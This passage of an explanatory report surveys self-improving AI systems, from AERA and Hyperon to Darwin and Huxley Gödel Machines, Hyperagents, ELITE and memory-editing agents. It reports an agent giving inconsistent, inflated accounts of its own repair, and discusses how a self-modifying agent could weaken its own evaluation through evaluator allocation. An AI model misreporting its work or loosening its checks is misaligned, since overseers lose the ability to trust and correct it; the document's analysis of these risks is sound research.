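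In the second, much harder experiment, the developers discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and an aluminium can, using a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 was given no grammar. S1 watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and again made no errors afterwards in either role. Nivel and colleagues say S1 had to watch for longer because far more sentences were possible.

The best evidence that S1 had learned more than a fixed sequence came from how it handled a time limit. S1 had seen the interviewer cut the interviewee off near the end of an interview, but it had never seen long answers to the first questions. When S1 was the interviewer and the human deliberately gave such answers, S1 interrupted because its rules predicted that the interview would run over time.

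Analysts compared the conversations by searching the recordings for sequences of events that recurred with similar timing. Many of the same patterns appeared whether two people were talking or S1 had taken either role, although the human pairs produced somewhat more complex ones. Nivel and colleagues also inspected the videos and found no mistakes.

S1 made no errors in the second experiment's test sessions, which lasted tens of minutes each. At the pace S1 had observed, about 400 turns an hour, a 30-minute session contains about 200 turns, and zero errors in 200 independent turns is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. S1 also talked to only one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues expect the skills to carry over to other people, since the developers were not actors and followed no script, but they did not test this.

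The experiments are good evidence that a small seed can grow into a working set of skills without a programmer writing each one, an impressive result for 2013. They provide little evidence on whether improvement speeds up. S1 watched until it could predict the main events, and the two tasks were too different for their learning times to show whether earlier gains made later ones easier. Because learning depended on surprise, S1 also struggled with hidden causes and could not devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. Its rules could express only linear relationships directly. Nivel and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the approach would scale.

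AERA's designers regarded an earlier system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) by the AI researcher Pei Wang, as especially close to theirs. AERA takes from Wang the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing resources. "Non-axiomatic" means that NARS treats no statement as certain, so each belief is supported only by experience. Wang defined the logic of NARS in nine levels, and the 2013 implementation reached the sixth. Much of the adaptation in both systems consists of adjusting the strength of beliefs and the effort spent on them. These adjustments can greatly alter behaviour, but they are shallower than changing how the system reasons.

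### Knowledge and programs in one graph

Hyperon aims at the deeper kind of change. It is a redesign of OpenCog, an open-source project whose older software was hard to scale and use. OpenCog grew out of Novamente, a system Wang also worked on.

Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a graph whose links can connect other links as well as individual items. This lets it hold both complicated statements and programs, which have a similar nested form. The team designed a programming language, MeTTa, for the Atomspace. A MeTTa program is itself part of the graph, and running it transforms parts of the graph.

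Goertzel and colleagues illustrate MeTTa with a rule that anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. If the Atomspace also records that Fritz does both, MeTTa can apply the rule to conclude that Fritz is a frog. Hyperon stores both the rule and the facts as entries in the Atomspace, whereas an ordinary program would treat the rule as code and the facts as data. A Hyperon program could therefore look up the rule, delete it and add a stricter one, which the next query would use. MeTTa includes functions for adding and removing entries, and a program can use them to rewrite its own code completely.

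MeTTa only carries out the edit, so Hyperon needs another program to judge whether the edit was a good idea, whereas AERA keeps or discards a rule based on its score. MeTTa's flexibility also makes it easier to break things by accident. Co-author Adam Vandervorst describes a developer who had used a comma to mean a pair of items. Somebody then changed MeTTa's matching function so that a comma marked a query with several parts, and the developer's code stopped working. A system that edits its own language could break its own code in the same way, and the fault might appear far from the edit that caused it.

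A Hyperon system also cannot inspect the contents of some items in the graph. MeTTa programs can call code in other languages, including whole neural networks, which appear in the Atomspace as single items. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, points out that a system cannot reason over Python code as it can over knowledge in the Atomspace. A Hyperon system that relies more on a language model can therefore read and rewrite less of what produces its behaviour.

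### The hoped-for cycle

Goertzel and colleagues hope that this openness will start a "virtuous cycle" in which a little self-understanding would make the system a little smarter, which would let it understand itself a little better. They claim only that the Atomspace removes obstacles to self-understanding. If the reasoning algorithms are good enough, nothing in the way the system stores its knowledge prevents them from examining that knowledge. That makes the cycle possible, but it does not support Good's unstated premise that each gain makes the next at least as easy.

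Nil Geisweiller, who leads work on several of Hyperon's reasoning methods, proposes a more specific version, in which a system could record which lines of reasoning succeeded or failed and learn from these records where to look first. This would make it easier to prove that a change to the system is an improvement, as in a Gödel machine. But the system needs at least one such proof to learn from. Geisweiller suggests beginning with simple changes, such as adjusting one setting. He also hopes that experience with ordinary problems will help with problems about the system itself, though he says it remains to be seen how much.

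For larger changes, Goertzel and colleagues propose using GOLEM, a design Goertzel outlined in 2014. A base program acts in the world while an outer program searches for better designs for it. The outer program tests a new design before installing it and can restore the old one if something goes wrong. Its goals might stay fixed or change slowly with experience, and Goertzel and colleagues say that nobody understands well how goals would develop in such a system.

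Whether GOLEM modifies itself depends on where one draws its boundary. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) counts a change as self-modification only if the process that produced it belongs to the system and runs as part of its operation. By this test, the base program alone does not modify itself, because the outer program rewrites it, but the two programs together do. Drawing the boundary around both raises the question of whether the outer program's own code can change. If it cannot, the improvement procedure never gets better, but if it can, the tests and the ability to restore an old version are open to change as well.

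Hyperon is meant to keep its core algorithms fixed until it passes human-level intelligence, while its knowledge and problem-solving habits change. Once it passes that level, Goertzel and colleagues expect it to become self-designing fairly quickly. The restriction would therefore end at the point when the system became harder for people to check.

All of this was a plan in 2023. The Hyperon team had preliminary versions of the MeTTa interpreter and of an Atomspace spread over several machines, and researchers were using MeTTa for early experiments. The team acknowledged that its systems lacked many aspects of intelligence found in a one-year-old child. It reported no experiment in which Hyperon improved its own reasoning methods and then used the improved methods to make a further improvement.

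### An agent that reported its own repair

Goertzel's 2025 conference paper *OpenCog Hyperon* calls the design "a practical path" in its subtitle. His *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026) gives a clearer picture of what runs. It describes an agent called OmegaClaw, which uses a language model for conversation and the Atomspace for memory and some symbolic reasoning. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, the organisation behind much of Hyperon, wrote the agent's first few hundred lines in MeTTa. The agent runs continuously, using a computer and the internet, rather than waiting for each new message.

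Goertzel gave one such agent, Max Botnick, a mathematical paper he had produced with several language models. The paper argued that honesty usually benefits an intelligent system that can inspect and change itself. The agent objected that the argument assumed such a system could detect its own inconsistencies, when a system that keeps its beliefs in separate compartments may never compare two that conflict. The agent proposed regular checks across compartments, whether or not the system had noticed a problem. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about such checks to the paper.

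This criticism was useful and led a person to improve a piece of mathematics. By its own account, though, the agent had not put its new checks into operation, even though the article's subtitle says that it "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When Goertzel asked a few days later whether it could make the change, the agent replied that it had written and validated the checks but that they were not running in its continuous loop. It offered to activate them.

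The test results also come from the agent's own account, which was unreliable on points that could be checked. The agent first said it could not open the link to Goertzel's paper, but later opened it. To support its objection, it cited an earlier review of seven of its beliefs about itself. It first said a colleague's questions had exposed five of them as inflated, and later said the colleague had caught two.

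The theorem's limit on dishonesty applies only if the penalty for dishonesty exceeds a repair cost divided by the share of hidden inconsistencies that the checks expose. The penalty must therefore exceed 3.5 times the repair cost if that share is two-sevenths, but only 1.4 times if it is five-sevenths. An agent that set its own penalty using the wrong share could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

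Goertzel says the agent is far from human-level AI and uses only a modest part of Hyperon. Work planned for the following year or more includes better control of its reasoning, the creation of new concepts, and closer links between the language model and the Atomspace. The current system is a language-model agent with a symbolic memory that it can edit. The article does not compare the agent's performance before and after a change to its code, so it does not yet provide evidence that the self-improvement cycle works.

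### A judge outside the agent

Yang's proposal responds to the weakness of self-reports. Each agent keeps a detailed self-model that includes its abilities, its limits and how it improves, but it cannot write the most important entries. Separate services fill in its permissions from signed records and its abilities from test results. The language model may interpret these entries and suggest updates.

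Yang uses "personal singularity" to mean a process in which such agents help someone approach the limits of what that person could feasibly do, while technology extends those limits. Yang distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence, but the proposal belongs with the others because it covers a whole system, including how the system should improve itself and its improvement procedure.

An agent may propose changes to its memory, skills, prompts, weights or improvement methods, which Yang ranks roughly in that order from low to very high risk. One failure is not supposed to produce a general rule. The agent collects verified experiences and proposes a change when it finds a repeated weakness. A candidate replaces the current version only if it meets all of these conditions:

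- its performance on held-out tasks rises by at least a set amount;
- its safety score reaches a set level;
- its risk exceeds that of the current version by no more than a set amount;
- any new permissions are ones that somebody has already approved;
- its history is complete and the old version can be restored.

Suppose the coding agent with the faulty file viewer proposes a new one that also needs internet access. The system rejects the change unless someone has approved that access, even if the new viewer raises the agent's score. The agent cannot alter the thresholds to get around this decision, nor can it alter the tests, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. The system also refuses the change if the evaluator is uncertain.

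The rule also applies when owners create new agents from existing ones, so combining two agents cannot create one with more authority than either parent. If one parent can read and write files and the other can read files and send email, their offspring can at most read files, and only if the owner agrees.

Yang adds a check on the improvement procedure itself. Before each change, the agent predicts its effect on factors such as quality, cost and risk, and the outside evaluator then measures the actual effect. For example, the agent might expect to solve six more tasks but solve only one more. Repeated errors like this lower confidence in its later proposals and may reduce the range of changes it can try. The check is sensible because a system can make changes that happen to work without understanding why.

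The acceptance rule can still pass useless changes because tests are noisy. If the rule requires a gain of two tasks out of 100 and each version is tested once, with as much noise as in the coding agent's test, a change that did nothing would meet the performance condition about 40% of the time. The protected area may also have a gap. Yang lists "evaluator allocation" among the things a system may change when it improves its own improvement methods. If this includes how much testing each candidate receives, an agent could weaken the evaluation of some changes without changing the evaluator.

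Keeping the judge outside also limits how far the agents can improve themselves without human help. They can get better at proposing changes, but people have to supply tests that stay difficult and measures of safety that stay meaningful as the agents improve. Yang reports no implementation and no study with people, and presents the design as a research agenda. The design specifies its acceptance rule in more detail than Hyperon does, but of the three, only AERA has had its central mechanism demonstrated in experiments.

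## How do present AI agents rewrite their own code?

Since 2023, researchers have built and run several agents that rewrite their own code. A language model that can edit any software project can also edit its own harness. Versions are usually kept or discarded based on their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. None of these systems changes the weights of the underlying model. They differ mainly in how much of the improvement procedure the agent can rewrite.

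### Turning an improver on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. Its own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. The initial improver goes through three steps:

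1. It asks the model for new versions of the improver's code.
2. It runs each new version on the practice tasks and averages the scores.
3. It returns the version with the highest average, which becomes the improver for the next round.

Later rounds can work differently because the model may have rewritten the improver's steps. For example, GPT-4 wrote improvers that used established search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

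In the main experiment, the practice task was to infer a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds, but with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. One of the improvers that GPT-4 produced also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about where to place facilities.

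Zelikman and colleagues do not regard this as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. The practice tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds are also fixed. The researchers also point out that an improver that gets better at the practice tasks does not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

The Gödel Agent (2024) uses a single system both to solve tasks and to modify itself, though its language model stays fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modifies itself by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program while the program is running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists it among the systems that can edit their own modification procedure.

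*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tasks used in such designs may not exercise the skills that self-modification needs, and that a system that pursues only immediate gains can get stuck.

### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine works only on coding, so that the agent's job and its self-modification are the same kind of work. Its central assumption is that a version that solves more programming tasks will also be better at editing its own program. The starting agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite files, but only whole files at a time. From there, the machine repeats five steps:

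1. **Choose a parent.** The machine picks an agent at random from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
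4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. **Keep it or discard it.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

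"Working children" are those that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the machine is slightly more likely to build on it than on the 50% agent with four children.

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20% of tasks and the best one solved 50%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51% of the same tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

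On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have done better than it usually would.

The edits were the sort a competent engineer might make. The machine gave its agents a way to view part of a file and to replace specific text. It had them attempt a task several times and use another model call to choose the best attempt. Another change made the agent try again if its proposed fix changed nothing besides test files.

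### How much did the recursion add?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the machine with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below are for the smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
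| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit has an archive but is not recursive, because improved agents never do the editing. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the gain on each benchmark therefore did not require a better editor. The rest is evidence that better coding agents also made better edits. They also broke their own code less often, as 51% of the child agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing.

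The SWE-bench comparison controls for the number of rounds but not for spending. The full run cost more than twice as much as the runs without self-improvement or without the archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The machine cannot change its model, its benchmark, its rules for choosing parents and keeping children, or the step in which o1 diagnoses failures.

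### Why keep the weaker versions?

Removing the archive did more damage than removing the recursion. Without an archive, all later edits build on any harmful one. Always building on the highest-scoring agent avoids this, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system, SICA, as working this way. But this approach also rules out any change that helps only once another change has been made.

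Suppose a coding agent replaces its simple file editor with a more precise one. The model keeps misusing the new tool, so the agent solves 35 tasks instead of 40. A child of this weaker agent then adds clearer instructions for the tool and solves 50. A system that always built on its highest-scoring agent would never have tried the second edit. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents.

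Test scores are noisy, which is another reason to keep lower-scoring versions in the archive. A child that scores slightly below its parent may actually be better, and discarding it would lose that improvement.

The Huxley Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber developed at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), changes how the search chooses parents. An agent's own score turns out to be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley machine therefore judges an agent by its whole "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

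clade metaproductivity = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

For example, suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 4, 5 and 6. Agent B solves only 8, but its three children solve 11, 12 and 13. The Darwin machine would favour A, because A has the higher score and both agents have the same number of children. The Huxley machine would favour B, because B's clade (B and its children) solves 44 of 80, or 55%, while A's solves 27 of 80, or 34%.

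The Huxley machine uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to build on. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results so far make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Agents with little evidence have a wide plausible range, so they have a fair chance of being picked even when another clade has a higher figure. The machine also runs fewer tests per agent. It tests agents one task at a time, and with its standard setting, 1,000 task attempts support about 63 agents, or about 16 attempts each.

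According to a theorem, a system that knew the true metaproductivity of every agent could, under certain assumptions, do what Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine does. The real system has only estimates from a limited number of tests, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared the Huxley and Darwin machines using the same starting agent and model. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the Huxley machine averaged 88.3% over three runs and the Darwin machine 86.7%, a difference of one task. The Huxley machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 16 hours while the Darwin machine took 43. Neither machine changed the model, the benchmark or its own search rules.

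### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the agent that carries out an improvement but not the instructions for deciding what to improve, which people wrote specifically for coding agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) identifies deciding what to improve as a bottleneck, especially outside coding. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at diagnosing or repairing faults in its own program.

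A hyperagent combines two parts in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta-agent modifies the program, including the meta-agent's own code. The loop resembles the Darwin machine's, without the separate diagnosis:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, again favouring high scores and few working children.
2. The parent's meta-agent receives the program's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. Its initial instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the code.
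3. The meta-agent decides what to change and makes the edits, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child's task agent and adds the child to the archive if it runs.

If the system later chooses that child as a parent, the child's own meta-agent does the editing. A change to how the system improves itself can therefore affect every later change in that line of descendants.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin machine's, although nobody had designed them for coding. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on two other kinds of work in a single set of runs. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring rule that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible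 in the final test. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin machine with instructions tailored by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The starting meta-agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

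The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review exaggerates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and still scored 0.49, so the improvement apart from formatting was probably closer to 0.20 than to 0.71. An existing human-designed AI reviewer scored 0.63.

Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin machine and the versions without recursion or an archive, but their lead over the hand-tailored Darwin machine was not statistically significant. The results support the claim that an editable improver can replace human tailoring for each new kind of task, but not that it does better than human tailoring.

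The meta-agents built themselves three tools: a record of scores across versions, a memory for conclusions and plans, and a check for agents that gave the same answer in nearly every case. In one run, they recorded in memory that version 55 was too harsh on papers and that version 64 was better balanced. After version 66 accepted 94% of papers, the meta-agents attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

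### Did the improvement methods transfer?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these meta-agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them the new task of grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Each meta-agent could produce up to 50 new task agents but could not change itself. They measured the gain from the first task agent to the best one.

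The starting meta-agent and agents from the hand-tailored Darwin machine both had a median gain of 0, while the transferred hyperagents gained 0.63. To find out which part was responsible, Zhang and colleagues then transferred the parts separately. The meta-agent alone gained 0.62, and the task agent alone gained 0.10. The benefit of the transfer therefore came from the method of improvement, not from skill at the earlier tasks.

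This is the most direct evidence from any of these systems that an agent has learned a reusable way to improve agents, but it comes from only five transferred hyperagents. The first task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta-agent that had already learned to fix such problems had an advantage. Formatting cannot explain the whole gain, since the final graders came close to the 0.67 scored by an established human-designed grader.

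The advantage from earlier experience also shrank with time. When the meta-agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hyperagents cannot change the model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also cannot change how the system picks parents. When Zhang and colleagues made that rule editable, starting from random choice, the agents reinvented versions of a standard method for balancing high scores against neglected options. With the editable rule, the average score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for purely random choice and 0.53 for the hand-designed rule, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues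 say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A fixed evaluator restricts what an agent can learn to do. For example, no benchmark can automatically score a new scientific paper, but benchmarks exist for reviewing papers because people have already accepted some and rejected others. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to evolve a reviewer and a writer together. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

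The system divides its search into periods called epochs:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which scores all the agents' work during the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, it evolves both the agents and possible new evaluators. It tests the new evaluators against a fixed set of human decisions or other known answers, called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, it replaces the frozen evaluator if a challenger does better on the anchor.
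4. After a replacement, it erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and it rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

Erasing the scores matters because a lenient reviewer passes some work that a strict one would fail. If the system mixed their scores, agents that happened to face the lenient reviewer would look better than they were.

The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, set so that the true figure has about a 95% chance of being higher. An evaluator that gets 8 out of 10 cases right has a cautious estimate of about 53%, while one that gets 70 out of 100 right has about 62%, so the system would choose the second. Even if every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the truth, the evaluator with the highest estimate could still be up to 6 points less accurate than the one it replaces.

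Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen agent with one that combined Hyperagents and the Huxley machine's search but kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, they added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. The Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks and the comparison agent solved 75.0%. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. Each figure comes from a single run. The DeepSWE result is still encouraging, but the Polyglot difference is too small to show much.

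The results are harder to interpret for work without a benchmark. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search itself, and no person reviewed the papers. The writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers, which may or may not mean that it wrote better science. In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. The advantage disappeared when Iacob and colleagues excluded the grader that came from their own search.

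The evolving evaluator helped with a known bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Its final reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind. Equal rates are the right target only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not test.

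Although the evaluator can change, a fixed anchor keeps this arrangement from becoming circular. The anchor is the set of human decisions that determine which evaluator wins. The underlying models and the program that runs the search also stay fixed. If agents could alter the anchor too, no outside standard would remain, which is a concern because systems have gamed their evaluators before.

### Improvement without benchmark scores

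Ren and colleagues went further in November 2026 and removed benchmark scores from the loop altogether. Their method, ELITE (short for Explore-then-Integrate), starts each round with one agent:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and the history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each improvement separately on a copy of the same agent.
3. Automatic checks discard copies that do not run, lack a required interface or change files outside the permitted area.
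4. The model reads the remaining copies, works out which changes complement or conflict with one another, and writes a compatible selection into a single new agent.
5. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its main functions. Otherwise the old agent stays.

In one round, for example, one copy could read a command's complete output, another could report whether the command had succeeded, and the new agent could do both. No step measures whether the agent solves more tasks.

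Ren and colleagues tested the finished agents only after the search had ended. ELITE rose from 60% to an average of 85.6% on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, within two tasks of the Huxley machine. It took about 5 hours and $8, compared with $30 for the Huxley machine and $45 for the Darwin machine, each of which needed at least 800 task attempts to guide its search. ELITE's agents also did better on two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE rose from 33.3% to 45.6% on the original tasks, while the Darwin machine reached 50.0% in a single run.

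This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues ranked a model's unaided judgement of its own work as the weakest kind of evaluator. Results from an early round suggest that the method had little need to identify the best edit, because almost any sensible edit to this starting agent produced a large gain. When Ren and colleagues later tested the seven separate copies from the first successful round of one run, six solved between 77% and 83% of the tasks, and the other solved only 3%.

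The combined agent from that round solved 81.7%. The later rounds together added 5 percentage points, or three tasks, though the score fell twice. The standard deviation of a single test at this level is also about 5 points, so this run is weak evidence that ELITE keeps improving an agent after the easy gains.

Without the automatic checks, the average final score was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. Benchmark scores were still useful for the tasks they measured. When Ren and colleagues kept the seven copies but chose one by its test results, the final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though they ran this version only once. "Evaluation-free" describes only how the system chooses its changes, since people still needed a benchmark at the end to find out whether the changes had helped.

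ELITE's model stays fixed, as do its checks and the overall sequence of proposing, implementing and combining changes.

### The limits of a fixed model

Rewriting a harness can only bring out abilities that the model already has. The Red Queen experiment gives a rough idea of how much this helps. With a simple harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8% of the held-out DeepSWE tasks when set to reason briefly and 83.0% when set to reason at length. With the evolved harness, it solved 82.1% on the brief setting, so evolving the harness improved the score about as much as longer reasoning did.

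On the longer setting, the evolved harness raised the score only from 83.0% to 85.7%. Its advantage fell from 13 points to less than 3, perhaps because a model that reasons for longer can work around a poor harness. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since ELITE started with an established harness and Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than the Darwin machine used, and still raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

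"Darwin Gödel Machine" envisages agents that would also rewrite their own training programs and produce new models. The experiment left this out because training a large model takes a lot of computing power and would have made the experiment far more complicated.

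## How does a system improve its own memory and weights?

The self-rewriting agents described so far changed their program code. A system can also change its model's weights or its memory, which is usually text. Memory is easier to edit because changing weights takes training, but training can alter what the model itself can do.

### Adding, revising and redesigning

If the coding agent records that its file viewer cuts off long files, it adds a memory. If it later installs a better viewer, the note becomes wrong, and correcting or deleting it revises the memory. The agent might still miss useful notes because it looks them up only at the start of a task, before it knows which files it will open. If it rewrites its program to check its notes whenever it opens a file, it redesigns its memory. Only a redesign changes the agent's architecture, because adding or revising notes doesn't change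 how the agent stores and retrieves them.

*A-MEM* (2025) presents a memory system that revises its notes extensively. It borrows from the Zettelkasten method of keeping many small, densely linked notes. Each note contains keywords, tags, a description of its context and links to related notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a new note can trigger changes to older ones. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code does this with two calls to a language model. The first writes the new note, and the second decides whether to strengthen links to neighbouring notes and rewrite their tags and descriptions. In tests with six different models, A-MEM beat existing memory systems on long conversations. However, neither call tests whether a rewritten note leads to better answers, and the note format and search method stay the same.

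ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of strategies and lessons for the model to read. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how ACE uses records of its own runs to extend and refine the playbook and remove duplicates. It can do this before the agent goes into use or while it is working.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds an independent check. One agent sets practice tasks in unfamiliar software, and a second attempts them and adds, corrects or removes memories. A third inspects the results without seeing the second agent's reasoning or memory. With its weights unchanged, the system fully solved 35 of 82 tasks on one computer-use benchmark, up from 31, and 34 of 67 on another, up from 33. The agent that set the practice tasks could see the test task's instructions, so these gains show how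 well the system prepares for a known task.

### Tracing a failure to one part of memory

Before redesigning its memory, a system has to find out which part is at fault. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, which treats memory as four parts that it can edit separately.

| Part of memory | What it does | Failure that points to it |
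|---|---|---|
| Skills (experiential memory) | Store reusable procedures | A skill is missing or wrong |
| Working-memory format | Sets how the agent records its current goals and their progress | The agent leaves out a goal or records it wrongly |
| Retrieval rules | Decide when the agent receives a skill, and which one | The right skill arrives late or never |
| Checkers | Compare claimed progress with what the tools returned | An unfinished goal counts as done, or a finished one stays open |

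One test task shows how the parts work together. A simulated shop customer wanted to return two skateboards and a smart watch, and to exchange an e-reader for a 32GB version. An ordinary agent got the customer's confirmation but never carried out either request. Recuris listed both goals as "pending". It supplied the skill for returns, and the checker marked the return as done only when the shop's system issued a matching receipt. The exchange was still pending, so the agent turned to it next.

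Recuris logs the goals, the skills supplied, the action, the result and the checkers' decisions at every step. After a failure, a separate meta-agent, which never changes, reads this log and chooses the part to repair based on where an edit seems most likely to help. This may not be the part that caused the failure.

To test the diagnosis, Yu, Wu and colleagues damaged one part at a time and asked an automated judge which part was at fault. The judge was right 13% of the time when it saw only whether the task had succeeded, 37% with an ordinary transcript and 65% with the full log. The researchers tested three of the four parts, so always giving the same answer would have scored 33%. The judge never identified faults in the retrieval rules from the transcript, because the transcript doesn't show when a skill fails to load.

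### From a log entry to an accepted patch

A failed exchange shows the whole process:

1. **Log entry.** The agent had to exchange an item for a different version of the same product. It gave the exchange tool the original item's number as the replacement. The tool acknowledged the request, but the order ended up wrong.
2. **Diagnosis.** The meta-agent attributed the failure to a gap in the skills.
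3. **Patch.** It changed the procedure for exchanges so that the agent first looks up a valid number for the new version. It left the rest of the memory alone.
4. **Gate.** A fixed program compares the old and new memories on the failed task and on a set of development tasks, some of which the old memory already solves. It accepts a patch only if the patch repairs the failure and stays within a preset limit on losses elsewhere. This patch passed.
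5. **Use.** Later tasks ran with the new memory, and the agent solved a similar task that it had not seen before and that it failed with the old memory.

A checker that compared the two item numbers might have caught the same mistake, so the diagnosis is a choice of which repair to make and doesn't establish what caused the mistake.

For the retail benchmark, the meta-agent learned from failures on 16 tasks, the gate tested candidates on 12 others, and 86 were held out for the final test. Twelve tasks are too few to detect small losses. Even with an unchanged memory, two runs on a set of about that size could differ by 12 percentage points. In one run, the gate rejected two candidates in a row, but the second later raised success on the 86 held-out tasks by 12 points.

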